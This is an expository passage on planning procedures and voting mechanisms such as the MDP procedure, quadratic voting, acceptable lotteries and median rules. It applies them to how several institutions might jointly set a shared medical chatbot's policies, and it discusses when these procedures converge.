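At a positive level, the MDP procedure stops only when the reports add up to the marginal cost. If those reports are truthful, Samuelson's condition then holds. The derivation above showed that every Pareto optimum with a positive level meets this condition. To show that every level meeting the condition is a Pareto optimum, we must also assume that marginal values don't rise with the level and that the marginal cost doesn't fall.

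Consider a move from the stopping level x to some other level x′. No principal i values the move at more than πᵢ × (x′ − x), because each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The total value is therefore at most

(π₁ + … + πₙ) × (x′ − x) = c × (x′ − x).

The move also costs at least c × (x′ − x), so no set of payments could make one principal better off without making another worse off. The same argument works for reductions, since the savings can't exceed the total loss. It still holds when marginal values depend on how much money people have, as long as everyone prefers a mixture of two outcomes to the one they like less.

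These assumptions can fail. If checking were useless until the pharmacist could cover a whole shift, every principal would report zero for the first hour, and the center would stop at zero hours even if eight were well worth the cost.

*A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods* (Laffont and Maskin, 1983) summarizes the main result for continuous adjustment, that each person's utility keeps rising and the plan converges to a Pareto optimum. If people report falsely, the procedure can instead stop at a level that only appears optimal.

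### Several decisions at once

A shared AI system usually has more than one setting to decide. The procedure extends to several settings if each principal reports a marginal value rᵢₖ for every setting k. The center then adjusts each setting according to its own gap:

change in xₖ = s × (r₁ₖ + … + rₙₖ − cₖ).

A setting at zero stays there if its gap is negative. Each principal pays the total value it reported for all the changes, minus a share δᵢ of the combined surplus. The proofs for the budget and for individual gains carry over by summing across the settings.

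The hospital, care home and clinic might also have to decide how strictly the chatbot refuses questions about doses, on a scale from 0 to 10. Changing the setting costs nothing, so Samuelson's condition requires the marginal values to add up to zero. Making the chatbot one point stricter than the current setting of 5 would be worth €3,000 a year to the hospital and €1,000 to the care home, but the clinic would need €2,000 to accept it.

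The reports of 3, 1 and −2 add up to 2, so the setting rises by 0.4 points. The hospital pays about €930 and the care home €130, and the clinic receives €1,070. If the center made this change in the same round as the first increase in checking, the clinic would pay €730 in total. Models of public goods usually assume that nobody dislikes the good, but the three proofs above hold without that assumption.

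As with the features of the house, each principal reports one number per setting in every round and doesn't have to explain how the settings affect one another. If more checking makes strict refusals less useful, the hospital will report a lower value for strictness in the next round. Green and Laffont noted that people also reveal their preferences only along the path the procedure takes.

The care home still has to say how much it values slightly stricter refusals, given every other current setting. The model of Bachmann and colleagues requires less, since stated preferences can take any form. An educational authority can ask a system to "Provide information about public and private institutions," but the MDP procedure can't use that request until someone turns it into a setting and a marginal value.

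Moving every setting in proportion to its gap also has a mathematical justification. In *Commodity exchanges as gradient processes*, d'Aspremont and Tulkens studied a version of the MDP procedure for private goods. They showed that the procedure selects the change that produces the fastest immediate gain, measured in the numeraire, among all feasible changes of the same size. The same reasoning applies to shared settings.

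However, what counts as the same size depends on the units. If the center measured strictness on a scale from 0 to 100, each point would be worth a tenth as much, and the first round would move the policy only a hundredth as far. The center can correct for this by giving each setting its own step size, but only if it notices the problem.

### What the center must know for itself

The center doesn't need to know anyone's utility function, but it must know the marginal cost. If an hour of checking cost €9,000 but the center believed it cost €6,000, it would continue to four hours, collect €24,000 and owe €36,000. If it believed the cost was €12,000, it would stop at two hours and collect €6,000 more than it spent. A company that both runs the center and provides the checking could keep the difference, so the principals have a reason to want an independent estimate of the cost.

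The center may not need to know what each principal can afford. Laffont and Maskin assume that a person's marginal value falls to zero as their money runs out, so someone with nothing left would report zero and pay nothing more. In Green and Laffont's procedure, which assigns cost shares in advance, the center has to know enough about people's resources to avoid bankrupting them.

Some procedures require the center to judge people's relative importance. *An Efficient Tâtonnement Process for the Public Good Problem* (Kakhbod, Koo and Teneketzis, 2011) proposes one that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, using weights the center already has. The center announces prices, and each person replies with a preferred level and contribution. Additional prices, one for each pair of people, push them toward agreement. The MDP center doesn't need these weights, but it must choose the surplus shares.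 The MDP procedure also has a common level at every round, whereas people in the other procedure may still be asking for different levels if that procedure stops early.

The center must also decide who counts as a principal, and the effects of leaving someone out depend on what they want. If the center left out the clinic, the hospital and care home would settle on 2.5 hours of checking. The clinic would get these hours free and gain about €6,900 a year, more than the €4,500 it would gain by taking part. But the strictness setting would rise by 0.8 points in the first round instead of 0.4, and the clinic would lose about €1,600 a year without compensation.

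These sums leave out the patients' interests unless the three institutions include them in the reports. Many public goods have natural limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fire protection in Lower Manhattan does not serve the Bronx. But a chatbot's answers can affect people who never use it, such as the children of someone who gets the wrong dose.

A principal can also gain by being counted twice. Suppose the hospital registered two departments as separate principals, each reporting half its marginal value. The level of checking would not change, but with equal shares the hospital would receive half of the first round's surplus instead of a third, and would pay €6,300 instead of €9,000. Computer scientists call the use of multiple false identities a *Sybil attack*, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* warns that collective alignment methods need robust verification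 to prevent it. Similarly, in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), groups report both their preferences and their sizes, so a group could gain influence by exaggerating its membership.

Future users can't report anything while the center is making its decision. In *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, only people who take part in training can be charged, and in simulations often only a handful are. Everyone who later uses the classifier benefits from those payments. The paper calls this a form of free riding and suggests that the system could subsidize the payments instead of collecting them directly from users.

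## Setting the shares and finding a means of compensation

Once the center has settled who counts as a principal, it has to set their surplus shares. In the pharmacist example, three hours of checking are worth €40,500 a year to the hospital, care home and clinic together and cost €27,000, which leaves €13,500 to divide. Equal shares give each of them €4,500. If the center gave the clinic a share of 1 and the others 0, the procedure would still arrive at three hours. But the hospital would pay €19,500 and the care home €13,500, exactly what the checking is worth to them, and the clinic would receive €6,000. (This assumes very small steps. With the earlier step size of 0.2, a principal with a share of zero would lose €1,620 in the first round.)

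Both results are Pareto optima, so efficiency gives no reason to choose one over the other. Malinvaud (1971), in *A Planning Approach to the Public Good Problem*, listed equitable treatment as a requirement separate from convergence and incentives for honest answers. The MDP procedure leaves that ethical choice to whoever sets the shares and the starting point.

### What the shares can reach

A Pareto optimum is individually rational if nobody ranks it below the starting point. A planning procedure is *neutral* if the center can reach every such optimum by choosing suitable shares. The French economist Paul Champsaur proved in *Neutrality of planning procedures in an economy with public goods* (1976) that the MDP procedure is neutral. If everyone reports truthfully, then for any starting point and any individually rational Pareto optimum, there are nonnegative shares δ₁, …, δₙ, adding up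 to one, with which the procedure converges to that optimum.

Champsaur assumed that utility functions are concave and that the procedure can follow only one path from a given starting point. *Neutrality of planning procedures* (Cornet, 1983) removed both assumptions. *Accessibility of Pareto Optima* (Cornet, 2026) gave general conditions under which a process that never lowers anyone's utility can reach every such optimum. These conditions cover barter between individuals as well as the MDP procedure.

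In the pharmacist example, principal i ends up with δᵢ × €13,500, so a share of ½ would give the hospital €6,750. But the center doesn't know anyone's utility function, so it can't calculate the €13,500 in advance. It can promise the hospital half of whatever gain there is, but not a particular sum. If marginal values also depend on how much money people have, the shares affect later reports and therefore the final level of checking, which the center can't predict either. Neutrality guarantees that suitable shares exist for each acceptable outcome without telling the center which ones they are. (Some designs that make honesty worthwhile give up neutrality and require equal shares.)

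Someone still has to choose the shares. Bachmann and colleagues argue that different stakeholders may deserve different weights at different stages of AI development, and that a democratic process should set these weights, for instance a deliberative council with expert advice. The council would need its own voting rule, so the same problem would arise there, but at least a developer would not set the weights alone.

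### The starting point and the value of money

Neutrality covers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than at the start, so the starting policy matters as much as the shares. Suppose a strict policy on drug doses is worth €10,000 a year more to the hospital than a lenient one, but costs the clinic €6,000 a year. If the chatbot starts out lenient, equal shares lead to the strict policy, and the hospital pays the clinic €8,000 a year. If it starts out strict, the policy stays the same and the hospital pays nothing. The final policy is strict in both cases, but the clinic is €8,000 a year poorer in the second because the developer happened to make strict the default.

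No choice of shares can undo this, because any payment to the clinic would leave the hospital worse off than it was under the strict policy, where the procedure starts. Sato, in *Equity and Fairness in an Economy with Public Goods*, describes a group of equity criteria that assume the initial distribution should not be considered just. A center that agrees must change the starting point before the first round, knowing that someone will object.

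An AI system has several possible starting points. Choo, Goldberg and Teh note in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) that people often judge a proposed system against the one already in production, a policy they approved earlier, or a conservative baseline. Each starting point favours different people, and existing users will usually do best under the system already in production.

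Money creates a second bias, because a person's marginal value depends on how much they care about another euro as well as about the decision. Suppose Ana wants a policy change and Ben opposes it just as strongly, but Ben is poorer and an extra euro matters five times as much to him. Ana reports €50 and Ben −€10, so the center makes the change. If they had equal amounts of money, their reports could have cancelled out.

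With equal shares, Ben isn't worse off, because he prefers receiving €30 to keeping the old policy. But he accepts partly because he is short of money, and across many decisions the policies will come to suit people like Ana.

Multiplying Ben's reports by five doesn't solve this. The center would then keep the policy unchanged, even though both people would prefer the change if Ben were paid €30. As long as people can pay each other, weighting the reports gives up possible gains. A center that wants to correct the bias has to give Ben more money beforehand or stop using money as the means of compensation.

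### What fails without money

People seldom trade their values for money. A patients' group may be able to say it wants franker answers about overdoses, yet have no idea what they are worth in euros, or find the question offensive. Without a numeraire, the MDP procedure loses its common unit, so adding a report of 3 from the hospital to one of −2 from the clinic is no longer meaningful. Either could also multiply its numbers by ten without giving anything up.

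The center also can't compensate anyone. If the clinic prefers a strictness of 4 and the hospital prefers 9, every setting between 4 and 9 is a Pareto optimum, because any move hurts one of them. So a procedure that never leaves anyone worse off will stay wherever it starts in that range.

The center could instead ask for rankings, which require no unit. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits what this can achieve. It applies to any rule for a finite number of voters that accepts every possible strict ranking of the outcomes from each voter and selects one outcome. If at least three outcomes can win, and no voter can ever get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the outcomes that can win is always selected.

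The theorem still applies when the decision is spread over several rounds. If each person had a way of answering that was always best for them, the center could collect everyone's rankings once and work out their answers itself. This would give a one-round rule with the same properties.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that honesty is always best. It doesn't imply that people will usually lie, or that lying will usually help them. It applies only to rules that accept every ranking and choose without chance. Payments avoid the theorem because nobody prefers less money to more, which excludes many rankings. The substitutes for money give up other assumptions, or give up the guarantee.

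### Equal budgets of voting credits

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed a planning procedure that replaces money with points. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, describe how it works. The center proposes a level for each of several public goods and gives every person the same number of points, A. Each person requests a change Xₖ in each good k, subject to

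X₁² + X₂² + … + X_K² ≤ A.

The center adds up the requests, revises the levels and asks again. It stops when the requests cancel out.

The squares discourage people from putting everything on one issue. If requests cost one point per unit, most people would do best by spending all their points where they care most. When the cost is the square of the request, each further unit on the same issue costs more. If someone's marginal utilities are m₁, …, m_K, and the changes are small, their best request is

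Xₖ = √A × mₖ ÷ √(m₁² + … + m_K²).

Requests are therefore proportional to how much the person cares about each issue.

Suppose the chatbot has two settings, strictness and length of answers, and everyone has 25 points. The hospital cares about strictness and length in the ratio 3 to 4, so it requests +3 and +4. The care home requests +4 and −3. The clinic cares only about strictness and requests −5. The totals are +2 for strictness and +1 for length. If each unit is a tenth of a point on the scale, strictness rises by 0.2 and length by 0.1.

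If the clinic multiplied all its values by ten, its requests would stay the same. This removes the advantage of wealth and the reward for exaggerating everything. But it also discards information, since someone who cares deeply about the whole policy has no more influence than someone with a mild interest in it.

When the requests cancel, the policy maximizes a weighted sum of utilities if the utilities are concave, so it is a Pareto optimum among the policies available without payments. The weights depend on the list of settings and on their units. The units can change where this procedure stops, whereas in the MDP procedure they affect only how fast a setting moves. Adding a setting that matters only to the clinic would also lead the clinic to move points away from strictness. Whoever writes the list of settings therefore has some of the power that a center with money has through the surplus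 shares.

Points have value only if people can spend them on several settings. With a single setting, everyone would spend their whole budget on it, and the requests would cancel out if as many people wanted more as wanted less.

*Quadratic voting* applies the same cost rule to votes, originally with money. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which people pay the square of the support they express, and the payments go to the rest of the group. The paper proves that this leads to utilitarian outcomes in large groups if preferences are quasilinear, meaning that an extra euro is worth the same to a person however much money they have. If a euro also matters equally to rich and poor, the option worth the most in euros has the highest total utility. Otherwise it may not, as the difference between Ana and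 Ben shows. *The relationship between the normalized gradient addition mechanism and quadratic voting* analyses quadratic voting with equal budgets of tokens instead of money.

In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) tried token voting on an AI policy with 177 people. (A DAO is an online organization that runs its rules as software.) Participants divided tokens among four ways an image generator could handle gender stereotypes when given a prompt such as "A nurse helping a CEO." The researchers compared quadratic voting with ranked voting, and equal voting power with a 20/80 split.

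Among participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, those using quadratic voting gave about 11 percentage points less support to using additional information about the user. Among blind participants in the United States, the voting method had no statistically significant effect. The distribution of power had no statistically significant effect in either group. The results suggest that the voting method can affect what people ask for, but the experiment didn't measure their values independently, so it can't show which method represented them better.

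### Trading one issue for another

People can also compensate each other with concessions. Suppose the hospital rates stricter refusals at +6 and longer answers at −2 on its own private scale, while the clinic rates them at −3 and +5 on its scale. The clinic would veto stricter refusals alone, and the hospital would veto longer answers alone, but both gain if the two changes are adopted together, the hospital by 4 and the clinic by 2. Nobody has to compare the two scales, because the center only needs to know that each total is positive.

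For small changes, such a package fails to exist only if the center can find weights, none negative and not all zero, that make everyone's weighted marginal utilities sum to zero on every setting. With two principals, this happens when they want exactly opposite changes in the same proportions, or when one is already content. Such weights are much more likely to exist with thousands of principals. If a chatbot has twenty settings and no package suits everyone, some group of at most 21 people is enough to block every package.

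Settings also work less well as compensation than money does, because everyone shares them. If the center compensates the clinic with longer answers, the care home gets longer answers too. A developer could instead use something that only the recipient gets, such as computing time, but this would give less influence to people who badly need computing time, just as money gives less influence to the poor.

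Deciding each issue separately avoids bargaining but gives up these gains. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, considers people with *separable* preferences, who want or don't want each item whatever else is in the package. If a rule can produce every combination of items and no one can ever gain by lying, it must decide each item separately, using a fixed list of groups, any of which can get the item adopted by supporting it. The chapter notes that such rules are generally not Pareto efficient. It adds that preferences about AI are probably not usually separable, since a very helpful answer may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

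### Lotteries over outcomes

When the center can't split an outcome, it can use a lottery instead. If two people want opposite policies, the center can offer each an even chance of getting their way. For a chatbot, this could mean randomly sending 90% of conversations to a more capable model and 10% to a safer one.

Choo and colleagues study how to find a lottery that every stakeholder will accept. There are n stakeholders and m options. Stakeholder i gives each option a private value between 0 and 1, has a private minimum τᵢ, and accepts a lottery if its expected value is at least τᵢ. In one of their examples, all three stakeholders reject at least one of the options:

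| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Value of option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each option is unacceptable to at least one of the three stakeholders, but all three accept a lottery over the options with chances of 25%, 60% and 15%, which gives them 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32 respectively.

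The center in this model does not know people's values or minimums. It can only propose a lottery and ask whether a person accepts it. It starts with a candidate lottery and asks people in turn. When someone refuses, the center works out exactly which lotteries that person would accept by mixing options they accept with options they reject until it finds where the answer changes. It then picks a new candidate that satisfies everyone whose limits it has learned.

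This always finds an acceptable lottery if there is one, and otherwise proves that there is none. If values and minimums are multiples of some step ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

n² + n × m × log(1/ε).

A randomized version concentrates on the people whose limits matter most. Its expected number of questions grows at most in proportion to

n × m × log n + min(n, m³ × log n) × m × log(1/ε).

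With five options and 100,000 stakeholders, m³ × log n is about 1,400, so, ignoring constant factors, the center has to learn the limits of only a small fraction of the stakeholders. It must still put some proposals to everyone. Choo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of options, the number of questions any always-correct method needs grows at least in proportion to n.

The proofs assume that people judge lotteries by expected value and answer without mistakes. If values could be arbitrary real numbers instead of multiples of ε, no method could always finish after a finite number of questions. The analysis also doesn't consider incentives to lie. In the example, stakeholder 2 could get a better lottery by falsely claiming a minimum of 0.72.

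When several lotteries are acceptable, the center breaks the tie by giving the first option on the list the greatest possible chance, then the second. In the example, this gives stakeholder 1 about 0.67 and stakeholders 2 and 3 only their minimums. If option 3 came first, stakeholder 3 would get about 0.38 and the other two only their minimums. The order of the list therefore determines how the surplus is divided, as the surplus shares do, so choosing that order is also an ethical choice.

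Adding chance to a rule doesn't by itself stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, when a rule uses rankings of three or more outcomes, only one kind of rule ensures that nobody can gain by lying and never selects an outcome that everyone ranks below another. It draws one person at random, with fixed probabilities, and chooses their favourite. People may also object to a lottery for a one-off decision, since the loser gets nothing from having had a fair chance.

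### Medians on a single scale

Honesty is easier to secure when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a scale and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the favourite levels of strictness are 4 for the clinic, 6 for the care home and 9 for the hospital, and the center chooses the median, 6. The hospital can't raise the median by claiming to want 10, and if it claimed to want less than 6, the median would move further from its favourite.

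The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the center can also add n − 1 fixed points of its own to the n favourites and take the median of them all. The result is still a Pareto optimum, and still no one gains by misreporting their favourite. For the three institutions, one fixed point at 0 and one at 10 give the ordinary median. Putting both at 10 gives 9, the strictest favourite, and putting both at 0 gives 4, the most lenient. A developer that wants caution on drug doses can build it into the rule this way, but it should do so openly, because the fixed points determine whose wishes prevail.

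Single-peakedness can fail even when the options have an obvious order. A doctor might want the chatbot to give either full dosing information or none, because a partial answer is the most dangerous. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. It would still be 6 if the hospital cared a great deal and the care home had only a slight preference.

### How much intense preferences should count

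Suppose a thousand users slightly prefer answers full of pictures, and fifty blind users can't use those answers at all. A majority vote would choose the pictures. Letting intensity count would protect the fifty, and if money were available, they might be able to compensate the thousand for a small inconvenience. Participants in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues saw quadratic voting with equal power as more equitable and democratic than the alternatives. (Proportional rules for shared texts offer minorities another kind of protection.)

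The main difficulty is that nobody can directly observe how strongly people feel. The amount they would pay also depends on their wealth, while credits show only which issues each person cares about most. Sharma and colleagues also warn that quadratic voting may give small groups more influence than their numbers justify. Such a group may be determined without having much at stake.

What a preference is about also matters. The Stanford chapter calls preferences *nosy* if they concern what happens to other people. Some are reasonable, such as not wanting a chatbot to explain bomb-making to anyone. Others threaten people's freedom, as the economist Amartya Sen showed with a story about a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody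 read it. If each decides only about his own reading, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

Sen proved that no rule can always follow unanimous preferences and also give each person the final say over some private matter. Counting intensity sharpens this conflict, because a strong enough dislike of other people's conversations could outweigh those people's wish to have them. The case for counting intensity is strongest when it reflects effects on the person's own life, as with the blind users. The numbers used in a planning procedure don't distinguish these preferences from preferences about other people's lives, so someone has to decide beforehand which preferences to ask about.

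### Values that are not for sale

Some principals will refuse any compensation. A religious hospital might hold that the chatbot must never give information about assisted dying, whatever the hospital receives in return. No finite marginal value in the MDP procedure can express this objection. If the hospital reports a very large negative number, the center may offer it a very large payment, which doesn't address the objection and rewards anyone willing to fake a similar one.

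The refusal has a different effect under each substitute. Under equal credits, the hospital can spend its whole budget opposing the information, but others can outvote it. Under a median rule, the refusal may have no effect. In the model of Choo and colleagues, it can become a veto. If the hospital's minimum equals its value for every policy without the information, it rejects any lottery with even a small chance of a policy that includes it. If a patients' group likewise rejects any chance of a policy without the information, no lottery is acceptable to both. If someone rejects every option on the menu, the search ends at once.

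Choo and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to change the menu, for instance by adding safeguards. The center could also let each institution set the policy for its own patients, but this won't satisfy a hospital that objects to anyone receiving the information.

The case for respecting refusals is that some commitments lose their meaning if a large enough payment can override them, and that a center that insists on a price will misrepresent the people who hold them. The case against is that people can claim to refuse without giving anything up, and that a veto for everyone would preserve almost any existing policy, including harmful ones. A workable compromise is to fix a short list of protected matters before the first round, under a rule that doesn't depend on who refuses most firmly, and to let people trade over the rest.

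## Getting the rounds to converge

Once the center has fixed the shares, the starting point and the means of compensation, it can begin the rounds. In the pharmacist example, the rounds brought the plan close to three hours almost at once, but this depended on a suitable step size and on marginal values that fell steadily. With other step sizes or preferences, the same rule can overshoot, circle or stop in the wrong place.

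### A quantity that keeps rising

The usual way to prove convergence is to find a single number that has an upper limit and rises whenever the procedure is away from a stopping point. Mathematicians call this a *Lyapunov function*. Some versions instead use a number that falls and has a lower limit. Negishi (1962), in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*, compares the function to a distance from equilibrium that keeps shrinking.

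For the MDP procedure, the sum of everyone's utilities can serve as this number. In continuous time, an honest principal gains at the rate δᵢ × gap², measured in money, where the gap is the sum of the reports minus the marginal cost. The shares δᵢ add up to one, so if an extra euro is worth the same to everyone, the sum of utilities rises at the rate gap². Limited resources put an upper limit on this sum, so the gap can't stay above a fixed size forever, because the sum would eventually pass that limit.

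In the pharmacist example, the total gain at level x is 9x − 1.5x², in thousands of euros a year. It starts at zero and can't exceed 13.5. The gap can therefore be larger than 1 for at most 13.5 units of time.

Adding up utilities here doesn't require the center to compare people. No one's utility falls, so a sum with any positive weights would work just as well. The center also never has to calculate the sum.

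This argument proves slightly less than convergence. It proves that the procedure is *quasi-stable*, d'Aspremont and Tulkens's term for a procedure where every point the path keeps returning to, ever more closely, is a stopping point. If only one stopping point is possible, as with three hours of checking, the path must converge to it.

By the same reasoning, a procedure that never lowers anyone's utility stays close to a Pareto optimum if it starts close to one. d'Aspremont and Drèze (1979) proved this in *On the stability of dynamic processes in economic theory*, assuming that no other outcome gives everyone the same utilities as the optimum. If the clinic's needs change a little after the procedure stops, the center can resume from the current level without risking a large swing.

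### How large a step to take

Real rounds need a step size s, and the rising sum no longer comes for free. In the pharmacist example, the gap is 9 − 3x, and the level changes by s × gap. A short calculation gives

new gap = (1 − 3s) × old gap.

The gap shrinks only if s is less than 2/3. Starting from zero hours, different steps give these levels:

| Step size | Gap multiplied by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
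|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.52 | 2.81 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |

With a step of 0.7, the rule gives −0.63 hours in the second round. Hours can't go below zero, so the level alternates between 0 and 6.3 hours indefinitely.

A step can also be small enough to converge but too large for one of the principals. In this example, an honest principal's gain in one round is

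s × gap² × (δᵢ − s/2),

which is negative if s is more than 2δᵢ. With equal shares, the limit is again 2/3. But if the clinic had a share of 0.05, it would lose money in every round at a step of 0.2, even though the level would still approach three hours.

The center can avoid these losses by asking each principal what the whole change is worth, instead of multiplying a marginal value by the size of the change. The hospital would say that the first 1.8 hours are worth €12,780, not €14,400. If each principal pays its stated value minus its share of the true surplus, no honest principal loses at any step that produces a surplus. But this question is harder to answer than one about marginal value, and the center has to choose the step before it asks.

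Adding principals makes a fixed step more dangerous. If n principals each have marginal values that fall by 1 for every extra hour, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − n × s. The limit on s is then 2/n, both for convergence and for avoiding losses with equal shares. With a thousand principals, s must be below 0.002. A center that kept the step of 0.2 from a trial with three institutions would multiply the gap by −199 each round.

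Dividing the step by the number of principals, n, fixes this by making the procedure respond to the average gap per person instead of the total. A step of 0.6/n closes 60% of the gap per round for any n. Very unequal shares still cause trouble, because the smallest share determines how large the step can be without causing losses.

With many principals, the center might also ask only a random sample in each round. *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (2026) analyses a price rule in which each update uses agents drawn at random from the whole population. With a fixed step size, prices very probably end up close to their target, with an error proportional to the step size. An AI system could likewise use a sample to estimate which way to move a shared policy. But it couldn't use the sample to work out what to charge the people left out, so the MDP procedure would no longer guarantee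 that nobody loses.

### Finding the step without knowing preferences

The safe step depends on how quickly marginal values fall, which the center doesn't know beforehand. It can learn this from its own records. Between the first two rounds with a step of 0.2, the level rose by 1.8 hours and the total of the reports fell by 5.4, or 3 per hour. The remaining gap was 3.6, so the center could divide 3.6 by 3 and add 1.2 hours, which gives exactly three. (If marginal values fell along a curve, it would only come close.)

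A simpler method is to start with a large step, keep it as long as it brings an improvement, and halve it when it doesn't. Henry, Drèze and Champsaur (1977), in *Stability Theorems with Economic Applications*, proved that a version of the MDP procedure with separate rounds is quasi-stable if it adjusts its step this way. With a step of 0.7, the proposed 6.3 hours would leave the three institutions €2,835 a year worse off in total than no checking. The center would reject the proposal, halve the step to 0.35 and arrive at 3.15 hours.

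With some preferences, the level never settles under any fixed step size. Suppose a regulation makes the first three hours of checking especially valuable, so that the reports total 13 below three hours and 5 above. The gap is either 4 or −4, however close the level is to three. With a step size of 0.2, the level eventually alternates between 2.4 and 3.2, and with 0.1, between 2.8 and 3.2. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) finds the same pattern in markets where buyers can switch abruptly from one good to another. Prices quickly get close to equilibrium, but how close depends on the step size.

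Shrinking the steps removes the remaining error, provided they don't shrink too fast. The price procedure of Kakhbod and colleagues uses steps whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets the center move as far as it needs to. If the pharmacist center instead started with a step of 0.2 and halved it after every round, it would stall at about 2.39 hours.

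### When prices go round in circles

The MDP procedure converges for many kinds of preferences because each round makes people better off. Price adjustment has no such guarantee, as Scarf (1960) showed in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* using an example with three people and three goods.

Suppose Ana owns one unit of bread, Ben one unit of butter, and Carla one unit of jam. Ana wants equal amounts of bread and butter, Ben wants equal amounts of butter and jam, and Carla wants equal amounts of jam and bread. Supply equals demand for all three goods only when their prices are equal.

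Suppose bread costs €2 and butter and jam cost €1 each. Ana is now richer, so she wants more butter. Total demand is 7/6 of a unit for butter and 5/6 for jam, while demand for bread matches supply. The price of butter therefore rises and the price of jam falls, and the price of bread starts to fall only later. The higher butter price makes Ben richer, which eventually raises the price of jam, and the high price keeps moving around the three goods without ever disappearing.

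Scarf proved this by showing that the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices stay constant if prices adjust continuously. In the example, these are 6 and 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the prices can never become equal.

Adjusting prices in separate rounds makes matters worse. Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025) note in *Tractable General Equilibrium* that prices in Scarf's economy then spiral outward. Scarf also gave examples with smoother preferences, and he concluded that instability was probably fairly common. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) found that average prices in a laboratory market with real traders orbited in the direction his model predicts.

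These cycles cannot occur when all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of one increases demand for all the others. Arrow, Henry Block and Hurwicz proved that price adjustment then converges from any starting point. Negishi calls their proof the most important of the early results.

To see why it works, take the good whose price is highest relative to its equilibrium level. All the other goods are relatively cheap, so people buy less of this one than they would in equilibrium, and its price falls. By the same reasoning, the price of the relatively cheapest good rises, so the gap between the two narrows. Bread and butter break the condition, because Ana wants less bread when the price of butter rises. Computing time and data storage could break it too if an AI system sold them separately to users who need both.

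*Effective Price Mechanisms* (Simon and Saari, 1978) considers more sophisticated price rules, which also use the rate at which demand for each good responds to every price. Some of these rules converge, but for twenty goods the center needs roughly 400 such rates in addition to the twenty demands. Simon and Saari proved that no generally convergent rule can use much less information. *Iterative Price Mechanisms* (Saari, 1985) adds that any rule with separate rounds that uses only a finite amount of information about total demand fails in some economies, even with two goods.

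These results rule out a rule that works for every economy, but one may still work for a particular economy. Goktas and colleagues proved that a modified rule converges in Scarf's economy. The center tests a price change, sees what people would demand, then returns to the old prices and adjusts them using those new demands. This turns the path of prices inward but requires a second question in every round. The rule also converged in simulations with up to 1,000 goods, after a search for a suitable step size. The general proof assumes that demand doesn't change too abruptly along the path, which is hard to check in advance.

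Taking smaller steps doesn't always make the rounds converge. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) studies prices for tasks that people would rather avoid, and shows that the simplest price rule can move away from equilibrium at any step size. A modified rule with shrinking steps does converge.

Negishi also points out that in Lange's and Walras's kind of price adjustment, nobody trades until the prices are right, so the adjustments don't have to make anyone better off. Procedures that let people trade along the way are generally more stable, and the MDP procedure shares this advantage because it changes the policy and the payments together.

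### More than one peak

The MDP procedure can still stop in the wrong place when values have more than one peak. Suppose the hospital, care home and clinic must decide how much detail the chatbot gives about doses, on a scale from 0 to 10, and changing the setting costs nothing. A little detail helps patients, a moderate amount misleads them, a lot helps most, and the fullest answers overwhelm them. Compared with none, the total value is €14,800 a year at 2, €12,800 at 4 and €25,600 at 8. In thousands of euros, the sum of the marginal values is

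−0.3 × (x − 2) × (x − 4) × (x − 8).

If the chatbot starts at 5, the reports add up to 2.7 and the level rises toward 8. If it starts at 3, they add up to −1.5 and small steps lower the level to 2. The process stops there because the reports add up to zero and Samuelson's condition holds, although a move to 8 would give the three institutions another €10,800 a year to share.

The Lyapunov argument still holds here, but it proves only that the procedure reaches a stopping point. Vietorisz's *Decentralization and Project Evaluation Under Economies of Scale and Indivisibilities* quotes Arrow and Hurwicz's warning that no method based on small uphill moves can ensure "arrival at the highest of several peaks".

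Vietorisz also describes the economist Hollis Chenery's example of a country that could profitably build a steel industry and an iron-ore mine together, but not either one alone. An adviser who assesses the projects one at a time will reject both. An AI system can make the same mistake with two settings, such as franker answers and a hotline to a pharmacist, if each is worth having only with the other.

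Price adjustment may have no stopping point. Suppose the shared car is available for ten hours, and Ana and Ben each want it for an eight-hour trip worth €48 to them and have no other use for it. Below €6 an hour they ask for 16 hours in total, and above €6 they ask for none. At exactly €6 they might ask for 0, 8 or 16 hours, so no price makes them ask for exactly ten.

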